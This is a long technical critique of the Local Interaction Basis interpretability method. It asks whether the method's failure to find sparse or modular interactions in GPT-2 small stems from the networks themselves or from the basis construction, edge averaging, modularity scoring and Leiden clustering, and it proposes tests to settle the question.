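| CIFAR-10, one seed | Accuracy within 0.1 points | 25 | Less than 1 |
| GPT-2 small | Loss within 0.1 | About 29,000 to 118,000 | About 40 to 150 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the thresholds differ, but the gap is very large. In the toy networks, each direction affects only one or two others, so a person can trace its effects. This is impractical in GPT-2. If every direction affected 40 others in the next layer and the edges were spread at random, a change in one direction could reach nearly 90% of the directions after two steps and practically all of them after three. With 150 edges per direction, it could reach practically all of them after two steps.

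### Did LIB do better than PCA?

On GPT-2, LIB produced only slightly sparser interactions than PCA. It tended to need fewer edges in some early attention layers and in most MLP layers, but Bushnaq and colleagues described the results as noisy. In their summary for Apollo Research's website, they said that LIB had not increased sparsity on GPT-2 at all compared with PCA.

On TinyStories-1M, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every attention and MLP layer, though the improvement was slight, according to the summary. The team thought the better result might be because the method suits smaller models, or because they could use a much larger sample of text for this model.

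Bushnaq and colleagues did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more text because they did not think a similar improvement would be enough. Raising the share of removable edges from about 80% to about 90%, for instance, would halve the number of remaining edges but still leave about 77 per direction in GPT-2. They judged that this would very likely not allow a fine-grained analysis of modules or a qualitatively different kind of interpretability work.

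The remaining edges in the graph come from layer normalisation, which rescales each list of activations by its own spread. Every input affects the spread, and the spread affects every output, so this step alone could connect every input to every output. The team avoided this by giving the variance, which measures the spread, its own node. The other layer normalisation edges were then mostly one-to-one in both bases. Neither basis consistently needed fewer of them, and the two models gave very different results. The density of GPT-2's graph therefore comes from attention and the MLPs, where the model does most of its computation.

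The team compared LIB only with PCA in these tests. The comparison shows that the Jacobian step made little difference in GPT-2, but not how far either basis is from the worst possible one. Counts for the original neurons, randomly chosen directions or an untrained model would help show how much of the density is specific to what GPT-2 has learned.

### Were the directions meaningful?

The team also examined individual directions in GPT-2 by collecting text passages that activated them strongly, weakly and at levels in between. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text. Most of the others the team examined had no convincing interpretation.

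Direction 105 in the sixth block, for example, was most active on the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", but other passages did not fit this pattern. Direction 109 was most active on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H. At the other extreme, it responded mostly to the token "cos". Neither pattern explained the passages in between, so the researchers suspected that a few unusual examples had produced the extremes. Three more directions, chosen at random, were no clearer. PCA directions were about as hard to interpret. Subjectively, sparse autoencoder features seemed easier to the researchers to understand than either kind of direction.

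Directions that are hard to interpret make modules harder to recognise by eye, but they aren't evidence that a model lacks modules. If a model had separate modules, rotating the coordinates within each one would make every direction hard to interpret without changing the boundaries between modules.

### What the claim of no modules rests on

Bushnaq and colleagues cautiously concluded that they had found no evidence of modularity in the language models' interaction graphs, but they gave less evidence for this than for their claim about sparsity. They said they would test the language models for both sparsity and modularity, but then reported only edge ablations. The paper gives no modularity score for GPT-2 or TinyStories-1M, no number of modules and no graph with the modules marked. The appendix with further language-model results contains only the percentages of edges needed in each layer.

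The remaining evidence is the density of the graphs and the team's inspection of them. The paper shows the graph for GPT-2's sixth block and describes the others as similar. To keep the plot readable, it includes only the first 50 directions in each layer, which covers 2,500 of the 589,824 possible edges between two layers, or about 0.4%. Apart from the effects of position in the text, the researchers could make little sense of the interactions. They state in the summary that they could identify no modules, which suggests that they searched for them, but the summary doesn't include results of a search either.

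Edge density alone does not determine whether GPT-2 is modular. If its directions fell into equal groups, with every direction connected to all the others in its group and to none outside it, five groups would use 20% of the possible edges and twenty would use 5%. The edge-ablation results are therefore compatible with anything from five to twenty perfectly separate modules, and equally compatible with edges scattered at random.

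A modularity score could distinguish these cases, at least for large and clear modules, because GPT-2's graph is too dense to score highly by chance. With edges of equal weight, five perfect modules score 0.8 and twenty score 0.95, while a random graph with 100 edges per node almost certainly scores below 0.2. GPT-2's score is the most important number missing from the paper. The team's inspection makes five perfectly separate groups unlikely, since the strongest directions in the published plot appear connected in every combination, but it is much weaker evidence about groups that overlap or are only partly separate.

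### Has anyone repeated the test?

The team also tested the version based on the final output, using modular addition and TinyStories-1M. In the modular addition network with 133 and 82 edges, this version needed 131 and 82. One of the authors reported, in reply to a comment on Bushnaq and colleagues' summary post, that taking gradients along a whole path from a baseline had made no qualitative difference.

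No independent group appears to have published a replication of LIB or a new test of it on language models. Apollo Research's public library, *rib (LIB)*, builds interaction graphs and ablates their edges for both transformers and simpler networks, so anyone with a few GPUs could compute the missing modularity scores. The library's documentation lists several ways of computing the basis and the edges, and labels the combination of Jacobians and squared edges the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version".

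The closest later work is SCALAR, a project mentored by Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the LIB paper. In SCALAR, Fillingham and colleagues ranked edges with integrated gradients and removed the weakest first, much as in the LIB tests, and their models included GPT-2 small. But their nodes were sparse autoencoder features, and they compared kinds of autoencoder with each other, not with LIB or PCA.

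They also replaced the single threshold with a curve that shows how far the model's output departs from the original as more edges are removed. For some layers the curves of two methods crossed, so which method looked sparser depended on the threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues had checked other thresholds for modular addition, but for GPT-2 they reported only the rise of 0.1. LIB's small advantage on GPT-2 might grow, vanish or reverse at a stricter threshold.

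*Shaped SAEs* (2026) also uses Jacobians to choose directions. It uses the singular vectors of an averaged Jacobian in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, to separate directions that strongly affect later computation from those that barely do. The aim is to help a sparse autoencoder use its capacity for the influential directions. Here the singular vectors prepare the activations for an overcomplete set of features, whereas in LIB they were supposed to be the features.

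## Could the construction of the basis have made the networks look dense?

A dense graph can come from a dense network or from poor coordinates. LIB gives essentially the same directions whatever coordinates it starts from, but its own steps could still mix separate computations. A full explanation based on poor coordinates has to cover the MLPs as well as attention, because Bushnaq and colleagues had to keep 5% to 20% of GPT-2's edges across both kinds of layer.

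### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation divides a list of activations by its standard deviation σ. If the d activations have mean zero, output i is yᵢ = xᵢ/σ, and for two different directions i and j

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = −xᵢxⱼ/(dσ³)

When both activations are about as large as σ, the cross-effect is 1/d of the direct effect of xᵢ on yᵢ. In GPT-2 small, each cross-effect is only about 0.13% as strong as a direct effect, but there are 589,056 of them. A naive graph would therefore look fully connected, even though the layer does little except rescale its input.

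Bushnaq and colleagues therefore split layer normalisation into two steps. They made the variance a separate node between the steps and left it out of the change of basis. All the cross-effects now pass through this node, which has about 768 incoming edges and 768 outgoing edges. The attention and MLP edges still stayed dense, so layer normalisation is not the cause of their density.

### Position in the text

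In the sixth block of GPT-2, a token's position in the text explains about 97% of the variance along the first four LIB directions. One direction separates the first token from all others, one rises steadily with position, and two follow sine waves. PCA found much the same directions.

Such directions are active in every text and can influence almost everything. In the team's graph, the first two connected strongly to most outputs of the attention layer, which makes sense because attention often depends on position. The direction for the first token also had the strongest effect on the variance node, since GPT-2's activations at that position are unusually large.

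Still, four directions cannot make a whole layer dense. If the first four directions in each of two neighbouring layers were connected to every direction in the other layer, they would account for about 6,100 edges, whereas GPT-2 needed 29,000 to 118,000. The four directions have a larger effect on the published plot, which shows only the first 50 directions per layer. There, the same connections would make up 15% of possible edges, compared with 1% in the full graph.

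### Near-equal effects and too little text

When two directions have the same average squared effect on the next layer (the same eigenvalue of the table M), LIB may return any rotation of the pair. Suppose that one computation depends only on x₁, a separate one depends only on x₂, and x₁ and x₂ have the same average squared effect. LIB may then return (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2 instead of x₁ and x₂. Each of these rotated directions affects both outputs, so the two separate modules look like one.

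In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues noted this freedom but expected that it would usually leave only the signs of the directions open. Exactly equal eigenvalues are indeed unlikely. Nearly equal ones cause the same trouble, however, because researchers must estimate M from a limited sample. If the true eigenvalues are λ₁ and λ₂, and sampling puts an error e in the off-diagonal entry of M, the estimated directions are off by an angle θ:

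tan 2θ = 2e/(λ₁ − λ₂)

An error half as large as the gap between the eigenvalues rotates the two eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees. An error five times the gap rotates them by 42 degrees, which mixes them almost completely.

For GPT-2, the team ran the Jacobian step on a small sample of 500 texts with 512,000 tokens, which took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU. It ran the PCA step on 50,000 texts with 51 million tokens. For TinyStories-1M, it ran the Jacobian step on 50,000 texts with 10 million tokens.

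The paper does not list the eigenvalues, so we can only guess the size of the problem. Suppose the largest is 100 times the smallest, with a constant ratio between neighbours. In GPT-2, with 768 directions, neighbouring eigenvalues would differ by only 0.6%. The relative sampling error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of independent samples. If every token counts as independent, the error is 0.14% and neighbouring directions rotate by about 12 degrees. But tokens in the same text are related, and if only whole texts count as independent, the error is 4.5% and the rotation 43 degrees. In TinyStories-1M, with 64 directions and far more texts, the same spacing assumption gives a rotation of less than 4 degrees even if only whole texts count as independent.

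Poor estimates could therefore have spoiled the basis for GPT-2 while barely affecting the one for TinyStories-1M. This fits the finding that LIB beat PCA more consistently on the smaller model. But even on TinyStories-1M the improvement was slight, so poor estimates are unlikely to be the only reason LIB failed to find sparse interactions.

Bushnaq and colleagues said they did not use more text on GPT-2 because a similar gain would still leave too many edges. This reasoning is sound if more text would help both models equally, but less convincing if sampling error is much worse for GPT-2, which has twelve times as many directions to separate. At the same rate, a run with 50,000 texts would take about 2,400 GPU-hours.

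The random signs that the team used to save computation are a smaller concern. In an MLP, each position affects only itself, so every sign is squared to 1 and the signs add no error to M. GPT-2's MLPs nevertheless had dense interactions. In attention layers the signs do add error, but typically less than the limited number of texts does. The team also tried using random signs to avoid a separate calculation for each direction of the next layer, but this caused large errors, so they did the full calculation instead.

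### Vanishing gradients in attention

A commenter on the summary post by Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that gradients might miss important connections in attention. An attention head scores the tokens it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When one score is far above the rest, softmax is *saturated*, and small changes in the scores have almost no effect on the weights. If two tokens score 20 and 0, the first gets all but about two billionths of the weight, and the derivative of its weight with respect to its score is also about two billionths. But lowering its score from 20 to 0 would halve its weight.

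Missing gradients could make a graph look too dense, even though we might expect them to make it too sparse. The edge-ablation test removes the edges with the smallest measured weights first. If an important connection has a tiny measured weight, the test removes it early and performance drops, so the network appears to need nearly all the remaining edges. LIB also uses ordinary Jacobians to choose its directions, so it could underrate a direction that determines where a head attends.

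Lucius Bushnaq doubted that this explained the failure, because gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given qualitatively similar results. Such a path passes through smaller activations, where softmax is less likely to be saturated. He added that saturation is partly a real property of the network, because two nodes that always communicate through a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit, although that bit may matter a lot. His reply counts against the objection, but he gave no figures and did not name the models.

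### Effects on the next layer or on the output

Basing the interaction basis on the final output, instead of on the next layer as in LIB, barely changed the number of edges needed on modular addition. The version based on the final output, the *global interaction basis*, needed 131 and 82 edges, against 133 and 82 for LIB. The features were very similar, and neither graph was clearly easier to interpret.

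The two methods match closely partly because they do the same calculation for the layer just before the output, where the next layer is the final layer. A one-layer transformer has few earlier layers in which they could differ. The team also reported similar results for TinyStories-1M, which is a better test because it has eight layers, but gave no edge counts for it and no results for GPT-2. Both methods also average over all inputs and allow only one basis per layer, which are the steps most open to doubt.

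### One basis for every head and every input

LIB uses one basis for all inputs, although the Jacobian changes from one input to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues had no proof that this basis gives the sparsest interactions. The derivation of LIB also assumes that activations and derivatives are independent, which is doubtful in attention because a direction may matter only when a particular head responds to it.

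Attention adds a second kind of averaging. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head compares tokens through up to 64 pairs of directions, one for the attending token and one for the token it attends to. Together, the heads have up to 768 directions of each kind. LIB has about 768 directions to represent all of these and the information that the heads copy. It can line up with every head only if the heads share directions or use ones that are perpendicular after whitening.

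Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, gave each head its own coordinates instead. A head's score for two tokens with activations x and z is xᵀΩz, where Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. The singular value decomposition of Ω splits the score into 64 terms:

xᵀΩz = Σₖ (x·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·z)

Each term is large only if x points along uₖ and z along vₖ. Franco and Crovella studied GPT-2 small on *indirect object identification*, in which a sentence mentions two people, say Mary and John, and breaks off just after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". They looked at cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token, and discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, often only two or three.

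The terms differed by head. One head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on a single term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used a broad range, as expected if it has to compare whole tokens. Each head used a fairly consistent set of terms when it attended strongly to a token and a completely different set when it did not. Scores were also sparse on 256 unrelated excerpts from The Pile, a large collection of text, so the sparsity is not limited to one kind of sentence.

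The number of terms is less convincing evidence than Franco and Crovella's interventions. If the 64 terms were random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, the positive and negative ones would largely cancel, and a typical positive total would also leave about three terms. In the interventions, they removed the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the selected directions. The model usually did worse on the task, even though this barely altered the activations.

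Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ran a better control in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They used another small language model, Pythia-160M, and a measure of sparsity that does not rely on discarding terms. Scores became sparser during training, but not when they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values the same. The sparsity therefore depends on the particular directions the heads learned, though it was much weaker in some heads than in others.

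They also explained why training might produce such directions. In a toy model with 20 features in ten dimensions, they trained a head to attend when one token contained a certain feature and the other token contained a second. The head's leading singular vectors lined up with these two features, which also became perpendicular to the other 18. The theory covers only a single head and does not address how several heads divide the directions of a layer, which is what matters for LIB.

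Even a single head can use different directions for different inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) traced the signals that cause heads to attend where they do, one prompt at a time. Most signals used only one singular direction. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the sentence began with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary". One head that copies the correct name to the output appeared in both groups but received markedly different signals. When the correct name came second, the signal marked it as the second item of a pair. When it came first, the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Because swapping two names can change the directions a head uses, a basis averaged over all kinds of web text may well blur many such distinctions.

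The same work shows that the size of a circuit depends on the tracing method. For this task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 154 edges, compared with 639 under an earlier version of the method. The new version matched each model component with individual directions and calculated effects through the actual softmax instead of a linear approximation. Because the comparison combines both changes, it does not show how much of the fourfold reduction came from using the actual softmax.

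These studies make it plausible that LIB lost structure in attention by averaging over heads and inputs, but their graphs are not directly comparable with LIB's. A circuit for one kind of sentence will be smaller than a graph that has to preserve performance on all text. Franco and Crovella also found that most earlier heads write something into the directions that a later head reads. The known connections stood out only after they kept only the few directions that mattered for the given input.

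MLPs have no heads to average over, but averaging over inputs could still explain their density, because a neuron's derivatives also depend on the input. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, included MLPs when they searched for the singular directions that a model needs for a given task. They gave each direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and penalised large weights. A small share of the directions was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour closely on the tasks they tested. Yet they found several overlapping functions within single heads and MLPs, and described the computation as "not strictly modular". Better coordinates for each task might therefore make GPT-2's interactions sparser without revealing separate modules.

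### Which explanations have researchers tested?

| Possible cause | Evidence so far | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Attention and MLP edges stayed dense after the team separated it out | None of importance |
| Position in the text | Too few directions to account for the density | An edge count with position removed |
| Saturated softmax | Gradients along a path gave similar results | Published figures for GPT-2 |
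| Next layer as the target instead of the output | Similar results on modular addition and TinyStories-1M | The global basis on GPT-2 |
| Too little text | A larger sample only for a different model | GPT-2 with more text, or TinyStories-1M with less |
| Near-equal eigenvalues | No direct test | The eigenvalues, and whether the directions are stable |
| One basis for all inputs and heads | Indirect evidence from studies of single heads and tasks | A separate basis for each task or head |

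Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. Researchers could split the 500 texts in half, compute a basis from each half, and compare the directions. If the directions differed, sampling error or near-equal eigenvalues would be a serious problem. Reducing the sample for TinyStories-1M to 500 texts would show whether LIB's advantage over PCA depends on the amount of data.

To test whether averaging over inputs makes the networks look dense, researchers could build a basis from indirect-object sentences alone and count the edges GPT-2 needs to complete them. They would need to compare this count with the one for the general LIB basis on the same sentences, because such a narrow task would probably need fewer edges in any basis. If the specialized basis needed far fewer edges than the general one, averaging would explain much of the apparent density. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*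 points out that extending this approach to a whole model is difficult because someone has to choose the subsets of data in advance, unless the method can discover them itself.

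## Could the graph and its modularity score have hidden modules?

Even in a perfect basis, a poor search could miss modules. After building the basis, Bushnaq and colleagues averaged each edge's strength over the data, took logarithms, and ran an algorithm that looks for the grouping with the highest Q. Each of these choices affects which modules can be found. The team described the search as a first proof of concept.

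### Why the weights are logarithmic

The logarithms come from the theory paper's argument that training favours modules that constrain one another little. Suppose one module passes a variable v to another through a weight w. If a change in the first module's parameters shifts v by δ, the loss rises by roughly w²δ². For the rise to stay below a cutoff c, the shift must satisfy

δ² < c/w²

A strong connection therefore tolerates only small shifts, while a weak one leaves the first module more freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that a connection of strength 1 removes some number g of free directions, which shrinks the volume of low-loss parameter settings by a factor of c^(g/2). A weaker connection has the looser cutoff c/w², so it shrinks the volume only by (c/w²)^(g/2). Written as a power of c, that is a loss of

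g · log(w/√c) / log(1/√c)

free directions. The loss is g when w is 1 and zero when w is √c, where the connection becomes too weak to matter. If √c is 0.001, a connection of 0.1 costs two thirds of g and a connection of 0.01 costs one third. Two connections of 0.01 therefore cost as much as one of 0.1, although their combined weight is only a fifth as large.

For the LIB graphs, the team therefore replaced each edge weight E with log(E/ε), where ε corresponds to √c. They used edge ablation to measure ε, the weight of the smallest edge the network needs to keep a high accuracy. Weaker edges would have negative logarithms, and they count as absent in the theory.

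The derivation assumes that the constraints are independent and that all connections of equal strength carry the same penalty. The theory paper offers the result only as a rough first guess at the right scale.

### Counting edges instead of nodes

The theory counts the variables that pass between modules, but the graph counts edges, which can make one shared variable look like a very broad connection. Suppose one direction affects 100 directions in another module, each with a weight of 0.01, and ε is 0.001. The theory paper allows adding up the weights of a single variable first, which gives 1, and the logarithm (to base 10) is then 3. Taking the logarithm of each edge first gives 100 edges of weight 1, for a total of 100.

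The team wanted modules with low *node connectivity*, the smallest number of nodes one would have to remove to disconnect a module from the rest of the graph. Calculating this took too much computation, so they knowingly used Q, which is based on edges, as a substitute.

Two graphs can have the same modularity score, Q, but differ in how many directions one has to remove to separate their modules. Suppose two modules each have ten directions in each of two layers and are fully connected inside, so that each has 100 edges, and ten more edges run from the first module to the second. If all ten start from one direction, removing that direction separates the modules. If they start from ten different directions and end at ten different directions, one has to remove ten. Q is 0.45 in both cases.

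GPT-2's position directions are probably an example of the first kind, since a couple of them affect most outputs of an attention layer. They could connect otherwise separate groups.

The theory paper had also proposed a different search, for the division with the smallest total of logarithmic weights between modules. Taken literally, this criterion favours putting everything into one group. The chance term in Q prevents that, but the term does not follow from the argument about free directions, so the score the team maximised is only partly derived from its theory.

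### One network with two very different scores

Suppose the directions in two neighbouring layers fall into ten equal groups. Edges inside a group have weight 1, edges between groups have weight 0.01, and ε is 0.001. For every unit of weight connecting a direction to its own group, 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 connects it to the other nine. The share of weight inside groups is therefore 1/1.09, or about 0.92, and the share expected by chance is 0.1. Q is the difference, about 0.82, which indicates strong modules.

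The base-10 logarithms of 1/0.001 and 0.01/0.001 are 3 and 1, so edges inside groups are now only three times as heavy as edges between groups. There are nine times as many edges between groups as inside them, so the share of weight inside groups falls to 3/(3 + 9) = 0.25, and Q falls to 0.15.

The score also depends heavily on ε:

| Edge weights | Inside a group | Between groups | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
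| Squared | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Logarithmic, ε = 0.005 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Logarithmic, ε = 0.001 | 3 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Logarithmic, ε = 0.0001 | 4 | 2 | 0.08 |

(The team's code stores squared edges. This makes no difference to the logarithmic score if ε is squared too, because every weight then doubles and Q stays the same.)

The high score and the low score measure different things. Someone who wants to study one group at a time needs to know how much of what a direction receives comes from outside its group. Unchanged weights measure this fairly well, and here the share is less than a tenth. The logarithmic score is closer to measuring how far the groups restrict each other's free parameters, which is what the theory is about. By that standard, hundreds of weak connections matter a great deal.

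The low score still matters. If ε really is 0.001, the network needs at least some of the 0.01 edges to keep its accuracy, so a researcher who ignored all of them would get a worse model of the network. But such a network would still be much easier to study than one without groups, and that would be hard to tell from a Q of 0.15. For practical interpretability work, the team should have reported both scores.

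### The Leiden algorithm and its resolution

Hundreds of directions can be divided in too many ways to check them all, so the team used the Leiden algorithm, which improves a division step by step. It starts with each node in its own group and moves nodes between groups whenever this raises Q. It then refines the groups, merges each into a single node, and repeats these steps on the smaller graph. According to the package description *Implements the Leiden Algorithm via an R Interface* (2024), the algorithm is designed to reach a division in which every group is connected and no local reassignment can improve the result. A division with a higher Q may still exist.

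With the resolution written as γ, the score it maximises is

Q(γ) = Σₖ (eₖₖ − γaₖ²)

Trying several values of γ can reveal groups at different scales, as the forum post *Community detection at various resolutions* explains.

In the example with ten groups, merging two groups raises the modularity score if the weight between them exceeds γ times the weight expected by chance. With unchanged weights, this happens only when γ is below about 0.09. With logarithmic weights and ε = 0.001, it happens whenever γ is below 0.83, and the best division is then a single group containing everything. The team lowered γ from 1 to 0.5 for the hand-picked modular addition network, and with these logarithmic weights the same setting would merge all ten groups into one.

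A resolution of 0.5 may still have been a reasonable choice for modular addition, whose graph is so sparse that most edges between groups are missing, but a setting tuned on a sparse graph may fail on a dense one. A search of GPT-2 would therefore have to cover a range of resolutions and report which groups persist.

### The wrong chance term

The formula for Q printed in the LIB paper contains an error that also favours large groups. With Eᵢⱼ now standing for the logarithmic weights, it reads

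Q = (1/2m) Σ (Eᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m)

The sum covers pairs of directions that lie in neighbouring layers and belong to the same group, kᵢ and kⱼ are the directions' total edge weights, and m is the total weight of all edges. Take one pair of layers in which everything connects equally to everything, and put all directions in one group. The edge weights add up to m and the products kᵢkⱼ add up to m². This gives

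Q = (1/2m)(m − m/2) = 0.25

The uniform graph has no modules, so its score should be 0. The usual formula divides by 2m because it counts each edge twice, once from each end, but the printed formula counts each edge only once. The documentation of the network-analysis library igraph gives a formula for directed graphs that also counts each edge once. It divides by m in both places, which gives the uniform graph a score of 0.

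Halving the whole score would not change which division scores highest, but the printed formula also halves the chance term, which is the same as setting γ to 0.5. In the example with ten groups and logarithmic weights, the correct division would score 0.10, less than the 0.25 for a single group, so an algorithm that maximised the printed formula would find no modules.

The formula is more likely a misprint, because standard Leiden software has its own formula for Q built in. The documentation of *rib (LIB)* lists no script for finding modules, and the paper's pseudocode stops after computing the edges, so neither shows which formula the team used. Anyone rerunning the search could first test the code on a uniform graph.

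Standard software has a different problem with layered networks. Its usual chance term assumes that any two nodes could be connected, but in an interaction graph only nodes in neighbouring layers are. If four layers, each uniformly connected to the next, are divided into an early half and a late half, two thirds of the edge weight lies inside the halves, compared with the one half expected by chance. Q is therefore 0.17, even though the network has no structure beyond its layers. With 24 uniformly connected pairs of neighbouring layers, equal to the total number of attention layers and MLPs in GPT-2 small, dividing the network into five groups of consecutive layers gives a Q of 0.63. The forum post on resolutions raises the same doubt about large graphs in which distant nodes would not naturally connect.

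A better chance term compares each edge only with others between the same two layers. Every division of a uniform network then scores 0. Some software already does this for a single pair of layers. According to scikit-network's *Source code for sknetwork.clustering.leiden*, its Leiden algorithm by default maximises Barber's modularity, a version of Q for graphs with two kinds of node, when it is run on such graphs. The printed LIB formula is also limited to neighbouring layers, so apart from its factors of two, it is closer to this better version than the standard Q is.

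### How small a module can the score detect?

Maximising Q can also merge small, well-defined modules. Suppose 30 groups of five nodes form a ring, with every node connected to the other four in its group and a single edge between neighbouring groups. This network clearly has 30 modules. Keeping them separate gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888, so the algorithm merges them.

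The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) explains why. In a large graph, the number of edges expected by chance between two small groups is less than one. A single edge between them therefore counts as a surprisingly strong connection, and merging the groups raises the score. Fortunato and Barthélemy found in *Resolution limit in community detection* that a group is most likely to contain hidden smaller modules if it has about √(2L) internal edges or fewer, where L is the number of edges in the graph.

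For one attention layer or MLP of GPT-2, L is about 29,000 to 118,000, so the limit is about 240 to 490 edges. Fully connected modules with up to 15 directions per layer could go undetected at the lower density, and those with up to 22 at the higher one. Many plausible circuits are smaller than this.

However, such small modules could not account for GPT-2's graph on their own. At the observed density, the graph could have at most twenty separate, fully connected modules, and each of the twenty would have 38 directions per layer and almost 1,500 edges, far above the resolution limit. That limit could therefore hide small modules in a dense background, but not a division of the entire layer into separate parts.

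*Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) points out that suitable edge weights can give a much finer resolution than no weights. They do this by making edges inside modules heavy compared with those between them. Taking logarithms of the weights has the opposite effect because it shrinks this difference.

A high Q can also arise by chance, and this risk is greatest in sparse graphs such as those for modular addition. A high Q there would be weak evidence of modules. Better evidence is that the groups in one network matched known frequencies. In GPT-2's much denser graph, the greater risk is missing a module.

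### Averaging over inputs can fill a graph

Each edge weight is a root mean square over the whole dataset. If different inputs use different edges, the averaged graph can be dense even though the computation for each input is sparse. Suppose every input uses a random 2% of the possible edges. The chance that 100 inputs all miss a given edge is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so together they use about 87% of the edges. With enough inputs, all edges end up with nearly the same weight and the modularity score Q approaches zero.

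The root mean square gives rarely used edges more weight than an ordinary mean would. An edge that has strength 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.01 but a root mean square of 0.1. If ε is 0.001, its logarithmic weight is 2, compared with 3 for an edge that has strength 1 on every input, so the rarely used edge counts two thirds as much. The team left other ways of averaging to future work.

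Averaging over inputs preserves modules that stay fixed. If a network has ten fixed modules and each input uses only one, the average still contains no edges between modules, and Q is 0.9. Averaging hides modules whose membership changes between inputs, for example when a direction works with one group in legal texts and with another in recipes. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced circuits in GPT-2 small where the order of two names changed the signals a head received, which suggests that such changes occur.

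To test whether averaging hides modules, researchers could keep the existing LIB directions, compute the edges separately for computer code, dialogue, news and so on, and look for modules in each graph. If the separate graphs had clear modules and the combined graph had none, averaging would have hidden them. Comparing these graphs with ones from random samples of the same size would show whether the type of text made the difference.

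### Inputs and effects can suggest different modules

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found reason to doubt that a network has one correct set of modules, as we have assumed so far. They trained 270 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to recognise handwritten digits, and discarded 21 that performed poorly. In each hidden layer they measured how similar every pair of units was, then searched for the grouping with the highest Q.

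They used two kinds of similarity measure. Upstream measures compare how units respond to inputs, either by whether their activations vary together or by whether the same small changes in an image affect them. Downstream measures compare the units' effects on the network's output or loss. There were four basic measures, each with a normalised and an unnormalised form, which gave eight groupings for every layer.

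They had expected the eight measures to agree broadly. The upstream measures usually agreed with one another, as did the downstream ones, but the two families agreed little with each other. Units that respond to the same things were often not grouped together by their effects. This mismatch was only slightly smaller in trained networks than in 500 untrained ones. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was also present before training, so such agreement doesn't prove that a network has learned modules.

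A second result is that dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the modularity score Q more than any other method Lange and colleagues tried. They had predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading functions over many units. Q rose because units became near-copies of each other, a kind of redundancy that has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense. They also questioned whether a chance model designed for random connections can be used to judge how much similarity between units is surprising.

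LIB avoids the problem with copies because PCA drops directions without variance, which leaves a single direction for two identical units. The disagreement between upstream and downstream groupings is harder to avoid, because each LIB edge weight combines the size of an activation with its effect on the next layer. If these two kinds of information imply different groups in GPT-2, the combined graph may show neither grouping clearly.

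One also couldn't simply apply the same similarity measures to LIB directions, because the method makes the directions uncorrelated and their average effects on the next layer perpendicular. The covariance between any two directions would therefore be zero. The downstream measure based on derivatives would also be zero if one applied it to the next layer instead of the output. The groups would have to show up in the edges or in finer details of how the directions behave.

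These experiments show that two reasonable definitions can give different answers for the same network, but they do not establish that language models have two conflicting sets of modules. The networks were tiny, and the task may have no modular solution. The experiments also grouped units within a layer, whereas LIB looks for groups that run through several layers.

### The method failed where the answer was known

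A positive control is a sample known to contain what a test should detect. If the test finds nothing in the control, finding nothing elsewhere is weak evidence that nothing is there. Modular addition was the positive control for LIB, and the search convincingly recovered the known frequencies only in the hand-picked network.

A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the result for GPT-2. Suppose there is a 50% chance that GPT-2 has modules, and the search never reports modules that don't exist. If the search finds existing modules 90% of the time, finding none should lower the probability that GPT-2 has them to 9%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the probability falls to just 44%. Five toy networks are too few to estimate the real success rate, and modules may be easier or harder to find in GPT-2 than in modular addition. Still, the paper gives no evidence that the rate is close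 to 90%.

The control also doesn't show which step failed. Only about half of the leading LIB directions in the modular addition networks belonged clearly to one frequency. This may not be a fault in the last layer, where the network combines the frequencies. In other layers, no algorithm can assign a direction that mixes two frequencies to the right group, so the basis is at fault rather than the score. One test would be to run the same search on a graph whose nodes are the known frequency directions. If the search recovered every frequency, the problem would be the basis. Otherwise, it would be the weights or the algorithm.

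A control for GPT-2 should also be about as dense as GPT-2. Researchers could place two separately trained copies of TinyStories-1M side by side, feed them unrelated texts, and mix their activations with a random rotation. The combined network would contain two large modules by construction, each a real language model with dense interactions. If LIB and the Leiden algorithm could not separate them, their failure to find modules in GPT-2 would be uninformative. Separating them would make the negative result stronger evidence that GPT-2 lacks modules, at least large ones that hardly interact.

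### What edge ablation can and cannot settle

The best reply to all these objections is that Bushnaq and colleagues had evidence of a problem that did not depend on Q. Edge ablation, which uses no logarithms, chance term or clustering algorithm, showed that GPT-2 needs 5% to 20% of its edges. A better score would not change that result. This reply holds for the graph's density, but flaws in Q may still explain why the team found no modules.

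But edge ablation does depend on the averaging. It ranks edges by their average weight and removes each one for all inputs, so it has to keep every edge that any common kind of text needs. If each kind needed its own random 2% of the edges, three kinds would together need about 6% and ten kinds about 18%, which nearly spans the range measured in GPT-2. Nobody knows whether GPT-2 works this way, but repeating the ablations on one kind of text at a time would show whether each kind needs far fewer edges.

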